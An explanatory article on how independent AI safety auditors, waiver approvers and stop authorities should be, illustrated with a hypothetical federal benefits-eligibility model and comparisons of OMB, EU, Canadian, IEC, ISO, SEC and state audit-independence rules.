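# Independence of auditors and waiver approvers in AI safety assurance, and who may stop a system

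## What auditors, waiver approvers and stop authorities do

AI safety assurance gives other people justified confidence that an AI system meets its safety requirements. An auditor checks the system, or the organisation that uses it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A waiver approver decides whether the organisation may go ahead without meeting one of those criteria. A person with stop authority can suspend the system without first getting anyone's consent. None of them is much use if people who want the system running can pressure them, so professional codes, engineering practice and some AI policy include rules on who may hold these jobs and what else they may do. Many of these rules come from older fields, such as financial audit and spaceflight.

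### A benefits agency and its model

Suppose a US federal agency that pays income support buys a model to clear a long backlog of applications. The model reads each application alongside the applicant's records and returns a finding of eligible or not eligible. It makes 40,000 of these decisions a month, about 1,900 every working day, and a letter goes out on each one unless a caseworker steps in. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system and is responsible for its effects. The vendor is the developer.

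| Who | What they do | Their stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Programme director | Runs the benefit programme and wants the model in use | Answers to the agency head for the backlog |
| Vendor | Built the model and maintains it under contract | Wants the contract renewed |
| Chief AI Officer | Senior official for AI across the agency | Has to promote AI and also keep it within the rules |
| Internal reviewer | Agency employee who checks the system's impact assessment and had no part in its development | Depends on the agency for a career |
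| Outside auditor | Firm that checks the model and the agency's use of it | Wants its fee, and probably more work |
| Frontline caseworkers | Deal with applicants and can correct single decisions | Meet the people whom the model gets wrong |

Under US federal policy this model is high-impact AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, defines the term in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, April 2025). AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure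 or public safety; or strategic assets. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one that used two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025).

OMB also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including determining whether someone stays eligible for a benefit, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must tell the Chief AI Officer in writing. Human oversight does not take a system out of the definition, so the benefits agency's system would still be covered if a caseworker clicked "approve" on every letter. The agency must test the model before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and offer appeals, among other minimum practices. If it does not follow a required practice,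 it must stop using the AI unless its Chief AI Officer waives that practice in writing.

### Four decisions, and why to keep them apart

Four tasks have to be assigned: deciding whether to use the model, judging whether it meets its requirements, deciding whether to excuse a missed requirement, and stopping the model if it goes wrong in service. In the benefits agency, the programme director decides on use, the internal reviewer and the outside auditor judge compliance, and the Chief AI Officer can excuse a missed requirement. It is less clear who stops the model, because OMB puts the duty to discontinue non-compliant AI on "the agency" without naming an official.

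A small agency that gives all of these roles to its programme director, who knows the programme best, leaves the director to judge the programme's own test results. Those results are seldom clear-cut, and a person with a backlog to clear will tend to read the doubtful ones favourably. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. The engineers' association IEEE had told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". Even if the director is scrupulous, nobody else can tell whether a doubtful result was passed on its merits or for convenience.

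This gets worse when the director can also approve waivers. Retraining a model may take the vendor months, so a director who can sign a waiver in an afternoon has little reason to wait. If the same director also decides whether to stop the system, switching it off would mean admitting they were wrong to choose the model, pass it and excuse its shortfall. It would also bring back the backlog.

Extra powers can weaken an auditor's independence. An auditor who can also grant waivers can waive a failed test before anyone else learns of the failure. At the next audit, the same person would be assessing a system that runs on a waiver they granted.

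NASA changed its structure for similar reasons after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the accident board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. NASA's training material, *Technical Authority Process*, cites the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". The board evidently accepted that one body could both own a requirement and waive it, but it wanted to take both powers away from the people who had a flight schedule to keep. For the benefits agency, the lesson is that combining roles does the most damage when the person holding them gains from the system running.

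Separating these roles slows approval. OMB tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level" so that approvals do not pile up at the top, and every extra signature delays a launch that may benefit applicants. Four decision-makers can also each assume that one of the others is watching. Writing a name beside each decision largely prevents this. The delay is harder to avoid, and whether it is justified depends on how much harm the system could do.

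### First-, second- and third-party review

The phrase "independent review" is imprecise. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts reviews more precisely, by who performs them. A first-party review comes from the person or organisation that provides the thing under review, or that is itself under review. A second-party review comes from someone with a user's interest in the thing under review, such as a purchaser. A third-party review comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

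Whether a review is first-party or second-party depends on what is being reviewed. If it is the model, the vendor's own testing is first-party and the agency's testing is second-party. If it is whether the agency uses the model properly, trains its caseworkers and handles appeals on time, the agency's internal reviewer is doing first-party work.

ISO/IEC note that when an external body acts on behalf of an organisation and under its control, the work counts as the organisation's own. An internal audit by a hired consultant is therefore still a first-party audit. If the benefits agency can direct an outside auditor's scope and edit the report, the audit is a first-party review of the agency's own conduct, even though another firm carried it out.

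Under M-25-21, the reviewer OMB calls independent works "within the agency" and only needs to have taken no part in developing the system, so no third party is required. This may be enough for some systems and too little for others, but dismissing internal review would be a mistake. NTIA considered both internal and external review important, and observed that an independent evaluation often starts from a self-assessment.

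### Waivers, accepted risk and rewritten requirements

Suppose the agency's rules cap wrong decisions at 2 per cent, which is 800 a month at this volume. In testing, the model gets 3 per cent wrong, which would be 1,200 a month. The agency still has more than one way to put the model into use.

It can grant a waiver. The cap stays at 2 per cent, and the record shows that the system fails it, with a reason and an end date. A waiver usually comes with a compensating measure, such as having a caseworker check every refusal until the vendor delivers a better version. NASA uses "waiver" to mean a documented authorisation that intentionally releases a project from a requirement after the requirement has come under formal change control. Under *NPR 8715.3E*, a set of NASA safety rules, every requirement applies unless someone formally grants relief, and requests for relief are an expected part of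 establishing proper requirements.

Accepting a risk means taking responsibility for the harm that remains. Someone must do this even when a system meets every requirement, because at an error rate of exactly 2 per cent the agency still gets 800 decisions wrong each month. OMB requires the person who accepts the risk to sign, and the agency must give that person the internal reviewer's comments when he or she decides. When a project departs from a requirement, NASA separates the waiver from the risk acceptance. A technical authority governs the departure, and the responsible manager must formally accept the resulting risk. Under that model, both signatures would be required: the Chief AI Officer would grant the benefits agency's waiver, and the programme director would accept the risk of the extra 400 wrong decisions.

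The agency could also rewrite the requirement. If it raises the cap to 4 per cent, the system passes. There is no waiver on file, no end date and no compensating measure, and an auditor who arrives next year will find full compliance. Sometimes the change is right, because the old figure was a guess or because human caseworkers do worse. But rewriting requirements is easy to abuse, and it matters who owns them. In an older set of slides, *Waiver Process*, NASA separated requirements about how the agency does business, which generally belong to the office that issued them, from requirements for a programme's product, which belong to the programme's own chain of command. The next level up still has to hear of any change or waiver that could affect it. By the same reasoning, the programme director may revise a target that the programme set for itself, but only the agency head may change a cap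 that the agency head imposed.

### Independence of mind and in appearance

The code of ethics from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA (2024), divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion without influences that undermine professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

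The second half is there because nobody can inspect a state of mind. An auditor whose husband runs sales for the vendor may be fair, but neither the agency nor an applicant who has lost her benefit can know that. The imaginary third party need not be an accountant, but has the relevant knowledge and weighs all the facts that the auditor knew or should have known, which makes the test more demanding than public opinion.

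IESBA names five threats to independence. A self-interest threat exists when a financial or other interest may sway the auditor's judgement. An AI testing firm that earns most of its income from one vendor faces this threat whenever it tests that vendor's models. A self-review threat exists when auditors must rely on earlier work by themselves or a colleague at their firm and may not evaluate it properly. If the outside auditor's consulting arm designed the benefits agency's fairness tests last year, the audit team will have difficulty judging impartially whether those tests miss something.

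An advocacy threat arises when an auditor promotes a client's position so strongly that the auditor is no longer objective. For example, an evaluator might tell a legislative committee that a company's model is safe, then take on the audit of the same model six months later. A familiarity threat develops more slowly, as a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems, are plainly exposed to this threat. By the third year they may take an engineer's word for why a test failed. An intimidation threat arises when actual or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively. Examples include a developer hinting to an evaluator that a harsh report will mean no access to the next model, or a programme director reminding an internal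 reviewer that the director writes the reviewer's appraisals.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a slightly different list of threats in its auditing standards. GAO keeps self-interest, self-review and familiarity, and has "undue influence" where IESBA has intimidation. It omits advocacy and adds bias from political or other convictions, taking on management's role, and a structural threat from the auditors' place within a government body. The structural threat is the main concern in the benefits agency. If the internal reviewer reports to the programme director, the reporting line is a problem even when both behave impeccably.

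### Independence without competence or access

An auditor can be free of all these threats and still lack the competence to do the audit. IESBA treats objectivity and professional competence as separate principles. A retired judge with no tie to the vendor would be independent and know benefit law, but might accept a test of the agency's model on only 200 decisions. In a sample of that size, a 2 per cent error rate produces four errors on average, and a 3 per cent rate produces six. Chance alone can change the count by more than two, so the test could not show whether the model breaches the cap.

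Auditors also need access to the relevant material. An outside auditor may be independent and skilled but see only a summary that the vendor wrote, while the vendor's engineers are skilled and can see everything but aren't independent. In March 2024, NTIA judged internal evaluations to be more mature and robust than independent ones, and noted that insiders have better access to the relevant material.

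Deployers can also lack access to the source code, the model or the data. OMB requires agencies in this position to test in some other way, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and getting results back. By querying the service, the benefits agency can count wrong answers on cases whose right answers it knows, but it will learn little about why they are wrong. Sending data to the vendor is weaker still because the vendor runs the test on its own product, so an auditor who relies on the results is less independent of the vendor.

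## Choosing how much independence a system needs

Independent review takes time and money, and a deployer can choose how independent to make it. The cheapest reviewer is a colleague who did not work on the project. A reviewer from a separate department in the same organisation is more independent, one from a separate organisation more so, and one from a body that the state appoints is the most independent. With each step, the reviewer has less reason to please the people who want the system running, but usually also learns less, because outsiders do not hear what engineers admit to one another informally.

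Safety engineers have long had rules for choosing a level of independence. These rules base the level on how much damage a failure could do, which few AI rules do.

### How safety engineers choose

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a reactor is too high. Engineers who follow it assign each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, SIL 2 allows fewer than one failure per 100 times the function is needed, and SIL 4 allows fewer than one per 10,000.

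Someone must also carry out a functional safety assessment, which The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes from an audit. In this field, an auditor checks whether people follow the safety procedures. An assessor judges whether the system is safe enough, including whether the requirements themselves are complete and sufficient, and then recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. A judgement like that leaves more room for pressure than a checklist does. IEC set minimum levels of independence for assessors in the first edition of the standard, in 1998. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, from an engineering company that sells such assessments, reproduces the 2010 version:

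| Integrity level | Who may assess |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person, but preferably an independent department |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, but preferably an independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation only |

Where the table allows a choice of assessor, the standard favours the more independent one if the developers have little experience of similar designs, or if the design or its technology is unusually complex or new.

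The terms "independent person" and "independent organisation" require less separation than they may suggest. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), US government guidance that draws on IEC 61508, defines an independent person as someone separate from the activities and direct responsibilities of the phase under assessment. That person could work beside the people responsible for that phase and report to the same manager. An independent organisation can be part of the same company. According to IEC guidance that appears in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a firm may use its own people if their management and resources are separate from those of the main development. A small firm, however, may have to hire an outsider to have even one independent person. ABB, another engineering company, notes that a shortage of competent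 in-house staff may also lead a firm to use outsiders.

An assessor's independence is also a poor guide to how thorough the assessment is. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university course text by Lundteigen, describes a typical assessment as a few days of preparation for one or two people, then one or two days of visits and interviews. The assessors only spot-check the main documents, so even a complete outsider can miss a great deal.

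Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, which grades hazards from ASIL A, the mildest, to ASIL D. It has four levels of reviewer independence:

- **I0:** the review is only a recommendation, but if the company does one, the reviewer must be someone other than the author of the work.
- **I1:** the review is mandatory, again by someone other than the author.
- **I2:** the reviewer must come from outside the author's team and report to a different direct superior.
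- **I3:** the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

For the overall safety assessment, the standard recommends I0 at ASIL B and requires I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. The hazard analysis gets an I3 review whatever the grade, because it sets the grade. Otherwise, a team that underrated its own hazards would get a less independent review of all its later work. AI rules that let deployers rate their own systems have this weakness.

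These standards apply to AI only by analogy. Lundteigen states that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions, partly because training data defines an AI system's behaviour only implicitly and engineers cannot review its code in the usual way. But these are reasons to make the reviewer more independent of the developer, since the standard calls for more independence when a system is novel or complex.

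### Technical, managerial and financial independence

A reviewer can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, which a single scale doesn't show. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, separates three dimensions of independence.

Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can. Managerial independence means they work in a separate organisation from the developers and the programme's managers, choose what to examine and how, and can report without the developers' approval. Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the reviewers' budget, so that organisation cannot cut it when the results look bad.

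Suppose the benefits agency hires a testing firm whose engineers have never seen the model and who write their own test cases. The firm is technically independent, but not managerially or financially, because the programme director picks the types of application it may test and pays it from the programme's budget. If the firm finds high error rates among applicants with irregular earnings, the director can spend the rest of the money on something else.

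Suppose the agency instead gives the job to an internal oversight office that has its own budget and chooses its own work. The office passes where the firm failed. But if nobody there can build a test set and the office reuses the vendor's, it fails the technical test. If the vendor's set contains hardly any self-employed applicants, the office will miss the same errors as the vendor. The firm is higher on the ladder, yet the office is better placed to report bad news. A deployer should therefore check all three dimensions before paying for a more distant reviewer.

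### What AI rules require

OMB requires only the lowest level of independence from US federal agencies, since a colleague who took no part in development can do the independent review. Under M-25-21, the Chief AI Officer must set up a process for this review, which must happen before anyone accepts the risk of a high-impact use. The memorandum does not require the reviewer to have a minimum level of skill or seniority, or a separate reporting line, and the official who accepts the risk may go ahead whatever the reviewer says. Small, short pilots can skip the review if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

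The condition about development works badly for a model that an agency buys. Nobody at the benefits agency developed the model, so a literal reading would allow the official who chose the vendor to review it. An agency that wants an independent review should read "development" to include choosing, configuring and testing the system.

OMB's rule is also the same for all high-impact AI. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, bases its peer review requirements on four impact levels, from brief and reversible effects at Level I to lasting and irreversible ones at Level IV. Level I systems need no peer review. At Levels II and III the department must consult at least one qualified expert, and at Level IV at least two. The experts may come from government, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor. The department must publish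 the review or a plain-language summary of it.

This is better than OMB's rule because it ties the review to the level of danger and lets the public see the result. But a department may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts, and journal referees do not usually examine how an office will use a system. The department also rates its own impact level using a questionnaire, so it has the same incentive that ISO 26262 guards against by strictly reviewing hazard ratings.

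The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the provider, usually the developer, to show that a high-risk system conforms to the Act before selling it or putting it into service. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who is eligible for public assistance benefits, the provider assesses its own system. Providers of certain biometric systems, such as those for remote identification, may do this only if they have fully applied recognised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

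Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The last condition matters because an assessor can also be biased against a system, and a competitor would gain from failing it. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the body may use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations. It also may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. Of the arrangements described here, this comes closest to review by a state-appointed body, but the state only approves the candidates, and the provider normally chooses among them.

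The legal minimum for reviewing the benefits agency's model would therefore vary widely by jurisdiction. In the United States a colleague could review it. In Canada it would probably need at least one expert, and in the EU its vendor could declare that it conforms. The risk to an applicant would be much the same in each, so a deployer cannot assume that the legal minimum reflects that risk.

### AI Assurance Levels

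While the rules above mostly determine who the reviewer is, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on how much the reviewer takes on trust. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. All four use outside auditors. A higher level means the auditor can be more confident in the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that the company's safeguards are poor.

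| Level | Length | What it adds | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Outside tests of one system, plus a small amount of internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Reruns of some internal tests, interviews across the company, and checks that the audited model matches the deployed one | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
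| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, and several teams with no shared dependencies | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

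At AAL-1, the auditor largely believes what the company says about itself. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered, but assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment. An AAL-4 audit should expose deliberate deception by a well-resourced company, and might be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

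Auditors must also be more independent at each higher level. AAL-1 requires only standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds accreditation, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a diverse set of clients for each auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and at AAL-4 governments would probably have to take part.

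Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, if companies invested in it, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027. They are very uncertain about the costs. The levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that an AAL-3 audit would catch the problems it should. A deployer can still ask any auditor the proposal's central question, which is which of the audit's findings depend on trusting what the vendor said.

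### Insiders know more, outsiders have less to lose

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, argues that outside assessment complements internal safety work but does not replace it. Internal teams know their systems and how they built them in depth. Outsiders bring other methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh view, which the Forum considers particularly valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. It adds that few organisations can do outside assessments well, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

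Much of this is right. Brundage and colleagues would also keep internal testing, and their auditors use the company's own documents. They disagree with the Forum about who decides when outsiders come in. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Brundage and colleagues object that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A developer that invites outsiders only when it sees a use for them is unlikely to have them examine a problem it has overlooked or would rather not find.

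It also matters what the outsiders do. The Forum describes three functions, and they provide unequal amounts of independence:

- **Supplementation** gives the developer extra expertise or staff. If the developer directs the work, this is still first-party review under the ISO/IEC definitions.
- **Confirmation** means repeating the developer's tests or examining its methods and reasoning. It can expose coding errors, biased scoring and gaps in coverage, but the assessor works within the developer's framework.
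- **Robustness** testing lets assessors choose their own methods. It is the best check on whether a safety claim depends on how the developer happened to test it.

A company that reports "third-party assessment" should say which of these it means.

The usual argument for outside assessors, that they can speak more freely than employees, holds only if they can manage without the developer as a client. An assessor that depends on a developer for access has a lot to lose by criticising it. In the comments on a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one reader compared this with Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that in the reader's telling stayed quiet about Enron because the client was too big to lose. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning, but said Redwood depended little on official relationships with developers.

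In the same post, Shlegeris suggests a way to ease the trade-off by separating generating facts, for example by running a test, from analysing the evidence to judge risk. He suspects that third parties should generate only a small share of the facts, with the company reporting the rest, and criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for conflating the two activities. On this view, insiders, who have the access, can do most of the measuring, and outsiders can judge what the measurements mean. The danger is that the outsiders may base their judgements on false numbers. Rerunning a sample of the internal tests, as AAL-2 auditors would, reduces that danger at moderate cost.

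### Where the benefits agency's model belongs

The benefits agency should have an auditor from a separate organisation assess the model before launch and after any significant change. The internal reviewer should still carry out the review that OMB requires. The internal reviewer can also assemble the evidence, while the auditor reruns a sample of the tests and reaches its own conclusion.

There are good reasons to stop one step lower, at a separate department. Its staff would know benefit law, could open any case file and would cost less. Applicants can appeal, so most wrong decisions can be reversed. But the department would report to the same agency head as the programme director, and both want the backlog cleared. The agency has also never run a system like this, which under IEC 61508 would favour the more independent assessor. A flaw in the model would affect every similar case, and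 some of the people it wrongly refuses will never appeal.

Cost is a weaker objection when it is spread over the model's 480,000 decisions a year. Even at the estimated price of AAL-1, an audit would add between 63 cents and $1.25 to each decision in the first year. A model that answers one narrow question should be cheaper to examine than a frontier system.

The next level of independence, a state-appointed body, would address the worry that the agency might pick a lenient auditor, but rules on appointment and pay can address much of that worry more cheaply. The United States has no body that approves benefits models before launch, and waiting for one would leave applicants in the backlog. State appointment makes most sense where harm is irreversible. Here, caseworkers can correct decisions and applicants can challenge them.

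That answer depends on how the agency uses the model. If the model only sorted applications into a queue and caseworkers decided every one, a colleague outside the project might be independent enough to review it. If it could cut off existing payments without a hearing, a family might lose its home before winning an appeal, and the case for a state-appointed reviewer would be much stronger. Someone outside the programme should therefore check how the agency describes the model's use and rates its danger before the agency chooses a reviewer.

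## Testing an auditor for conflicts of interest

An auditor from a separate organisation can still have reasons to please the people it audits. It might own shares in the vendor, sell consulting to the agency or have just hired an engineer who built the model. Before the benefits agency signs a contract, it should ask each candidate about ownership, other business, share of revenue, past and future jobs, earlier work on the system, fees that depend on the result, and the length of the relationship. The questions should cover ties to the vendor as well as the agency, since the vendor could lose its contract over a bad report.

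### Five sets of rules

None of the rules below would bind the benefits agency's auditor, because they cover other kinds of audits. The agency can still copy them into the auditor's contract.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use software that helps choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines who counts as independent, and the definition covers ties to both the employer and the software's vendor.

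The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 computing operations to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

California regulates AI auditors through AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law does not require anyone to commission an audit, but from January 2029 only auditors on a state register may check the controls that companies need to comply with state law on AI. An executive order has since brought the register's opening forward to 2027, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026).

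Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has much longer experience with public company auditors, and its independence rule, Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, is the most detailed of the five.

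| Test | New York City | California | Illinois | EU Digital Services Act | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No direct or material indirect interest during the audit | No interest likely to impair independence | No financial interest in either direction | No conflicts of interest | No direct or material indirect interest |
| Other business | No specific rule | No business tie likely to impair independence | No specific rule | No related services for 12 months before or after | No joint business; a list of banned services |
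| Share of revenue | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Past jobs with the client | Must end before the audit | 12-month wait for staff responsible for the subject | Report must disclose conflicts | No specific rule | No auditing of periods when the person worked there |
| Future jobs with the client | None during the audit | No job talks during the audit | Report must disclose conflicts | No specific rule | One-year wait for senior financial reporting roles |
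| Earlier work on the system | Permanent bar | Permanent bar on auditing one's own material work | No specific rule | 12-month wait after related services | Covered by the list of banned services |
| Fees that depend on the result | No specific rule | No specific rule | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Length of relationship | No limit | No limit | No limit | 10 consecutive years for the firm | Five years for the lead partner |

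All five also have a general requirement that auditors be independent or impartial, so a tie that the specific rules don't cover may still disqualify an auditor.

### Ownership

A direct interest is a share, bond or option that the auditor holds itself. An indirect interest is held through something else, such as a fund that owns the vendor's shares. New York City and the SEC ban every direct interest but only material indirect ones. One share in the vendor therefore disqualifies an auditor, while a pension invested across the whole stock market normally does not. New York City applies its ban only during the audit, so an auditor could sell its shares the day before the audit starts and buy them back the day after it ends.

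Illinois also covers a developer's stake in its auditor, which is sensible because an audit firm would find it hard to fail a company that owned a fifth of it. But the Act does not define "financial interest", and its ban applies to the two organisations. If the engineer leading the audit used to work for the developer and still held $2 million of its shares, the report would have to disclose the conflict, but the ban would not clearly apply.

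Under the SEC's rule, an audit firm is not independent if any member of the audit team owns shares in the company being audited. The rule also covers team members' spouses and dependants. The benefits agency should adopt the same rule. This matters because many of the people who can test advanced models used to work for the companies that build them, and those companies often pay partly in shares. Selling the shares or replacing the team member easily solves the problem.

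### Other business with the client

An auditor that also sells consulting to the company it audits risks losing that business, as well as the audit fee, if it reports an unwelcome finding. The Digital Services Act bans auditors from providing services related to the matters under audit for 12 months before the audit, and requires them to promise not to provide any for 12 months afterwards.

The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) interprets "services" broadly, to include training, software maintenance, advice on internal controls and one-off tests of a platform's content moderation for the platform's own use. If AI law took the same approach, a firm that privately tested a model before release would have to wait a year before auditing it. A firm that had told a developer in private that its safeguards worked would find it awkward to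 report the opposite in public, which may justify the wait even though it seems harsh on testing firms.

Under the EU rule, however, a firm could earn millions from the same client for unrelated work, such as redesigning its payroll, without breaking any specific provision. The preamble also says the ban should not exclude firms that audit the client's accounts. The agency should therefore ask for the value of all the firm's contracts with the vendor.

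### Share of revenue

Suppose an audit firm has revenue of $5 million a year, including $0.4 million, or 8 per cent, from auditing one client. The same client also buys $1.1 million of consulting, so it provides $1.5 million, or 30 per cent of the firm's revenue. If a harsh report drives the client away, the firm loses nearly four times the audit fee. It could probably absorb the loss of 8 per cent, but losing 30 per cent might force it to lay off staff.

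None of the five sets of rules gives a figure for this. California's rules state only that reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a prohibited interest. That is enough to allow the 8 per cent, but whether the 30 per cent is acceptable is still a matter of judgement.

The accountants' ethics board, IESBA, does set limits, and it counts all fees from the client. For listed companies and other public-interest bodies, a firm that gets more than 15 per cent of its fees from one audit client for two years running must consider having an outside accountant review the audit. After five such years, it must normally resign. For other clients, the limit is 30 per cent for five years running. The invented firm, at 30 per cent, would be at twice the stricter limit and exactly at the looser one.

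The 15 per cent limit suits high-impact AI better, because applicants depend on the audit but cannot check it, much as investors depend on a listed company's accounts. A new testing firm may have only one client, which then provides 100 per cent of its fees. IESBA's two-year period allows for this, and the agency could allow for it too if the audit report states the client's share of the firm's fees.

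### Past and future employment

California bars people from auditing a subject if, in the previous 12 months, they had material responsibility for it while working for the client or took a material part in it. An engineer who ran the vendor's safety tests until March could not audit those tests until the following March, but someone from the vendor's payroll office could start at once. New York City's employment restriction covers only the period of the audit, so someone who had never worked on the tool could resign from the vendor on Friday and join the audit on Monday.

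Jobs that auditors hope to get are harder to police. California bars people from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a client while they work on its audit. An earlier draft of AB 1405 also banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law lets them start talks as soon as the audit ends. This is a weakness, because an auditor who wants a job with the client can write a lenient report and apply soon afterwards.

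The longer ban also limits where people can work, and the draft had to override California's law against non-compete agreements. The SEC's rule puts the burden on the firm and its client instead. If a member of the audit team leaves for a senior role in the client's financial reporting, the firm generally loses its independence unless that person had been off the team for a year. The benefits agency could write a similar clause saying it would replace the firm if the lead auditor joined the vendor within 12 months. The lead auditor could still take the job, but the firm would have a reason to discourage it.

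### Earlier work on the system

New York City disqualifies any auditor that has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. California bars auditors from evaluating systems, controls or assessments that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. A firm that wrote the vendor's fairness tests could not audit those tests, however long ago it wrote them, whereas the EU's rule would allow it to do so after 12 months.

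A time limit makes sense for a business relationship, which fades when the contracts end. It makes less sense when the firm designed the tests, because a mistake the firm made three years ago is still its mistake if the vendor uses those tests today. The agency should bar the firm for as long as its work remains in use.

An auditor that returns a year later may have to judge whether its own suggestions worked, because AB 1405 requires an audit report to describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. This would not normally break California's rule, because suggesting a measure is not the same as designing or running it, but a more detailed suggestion comes closer to design. If the benefits model wrongly refuses too many self-employed applicants, the auditor should say how far the error rate must fall and let the vendor work out how to lower it.

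### Success fees and long relationships

A fee of $300,000, plus $100,000 if the model passes, gives the auditor a reason to pass it. Illinois, the EU and the SEC ban such fees. California does not mention them, but the bonus would almost certainly count as an interest that impairs objectivity. A promise of further work can have the same effect as a bonus without appearing in the fee, so it matters who appoints the auditor and how often.

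Only the EU limits how long a firm may audit the same client, and its limit of ten consecutive years is generous. The SEC lets the firm stay but requires it to replace the lead partner after five years, which keeps the firm's knowledge of the client while breaking up personal friendships. This is the better model for AI, because a new firm would need time to learn the system. Five years may still be too long for an embedded evaluator, who sees the developer's staff every day.

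### What disclosure can do

Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and AI companies. Some laws already require part of this. Audit reports under the Digital Services Act must include a declaration of interests, and Illinois audit reports must list the people involved and any conflicts they have. In California, auditors that seek a voluntary state credential under SB 813 will have to report each year on funding sources relevant to their independence.

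Disclosure works best for ties whose seriousness is hard to judge in advance, such as a former colleague on the vendor's staff. It is a poor substitute for a ban on shares or success fees. An applicant who reads that the auditor owns part of the vendor learns that the report may be biased, but cannot tell which findings to distrust.

### Accenture and Anthropic

In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

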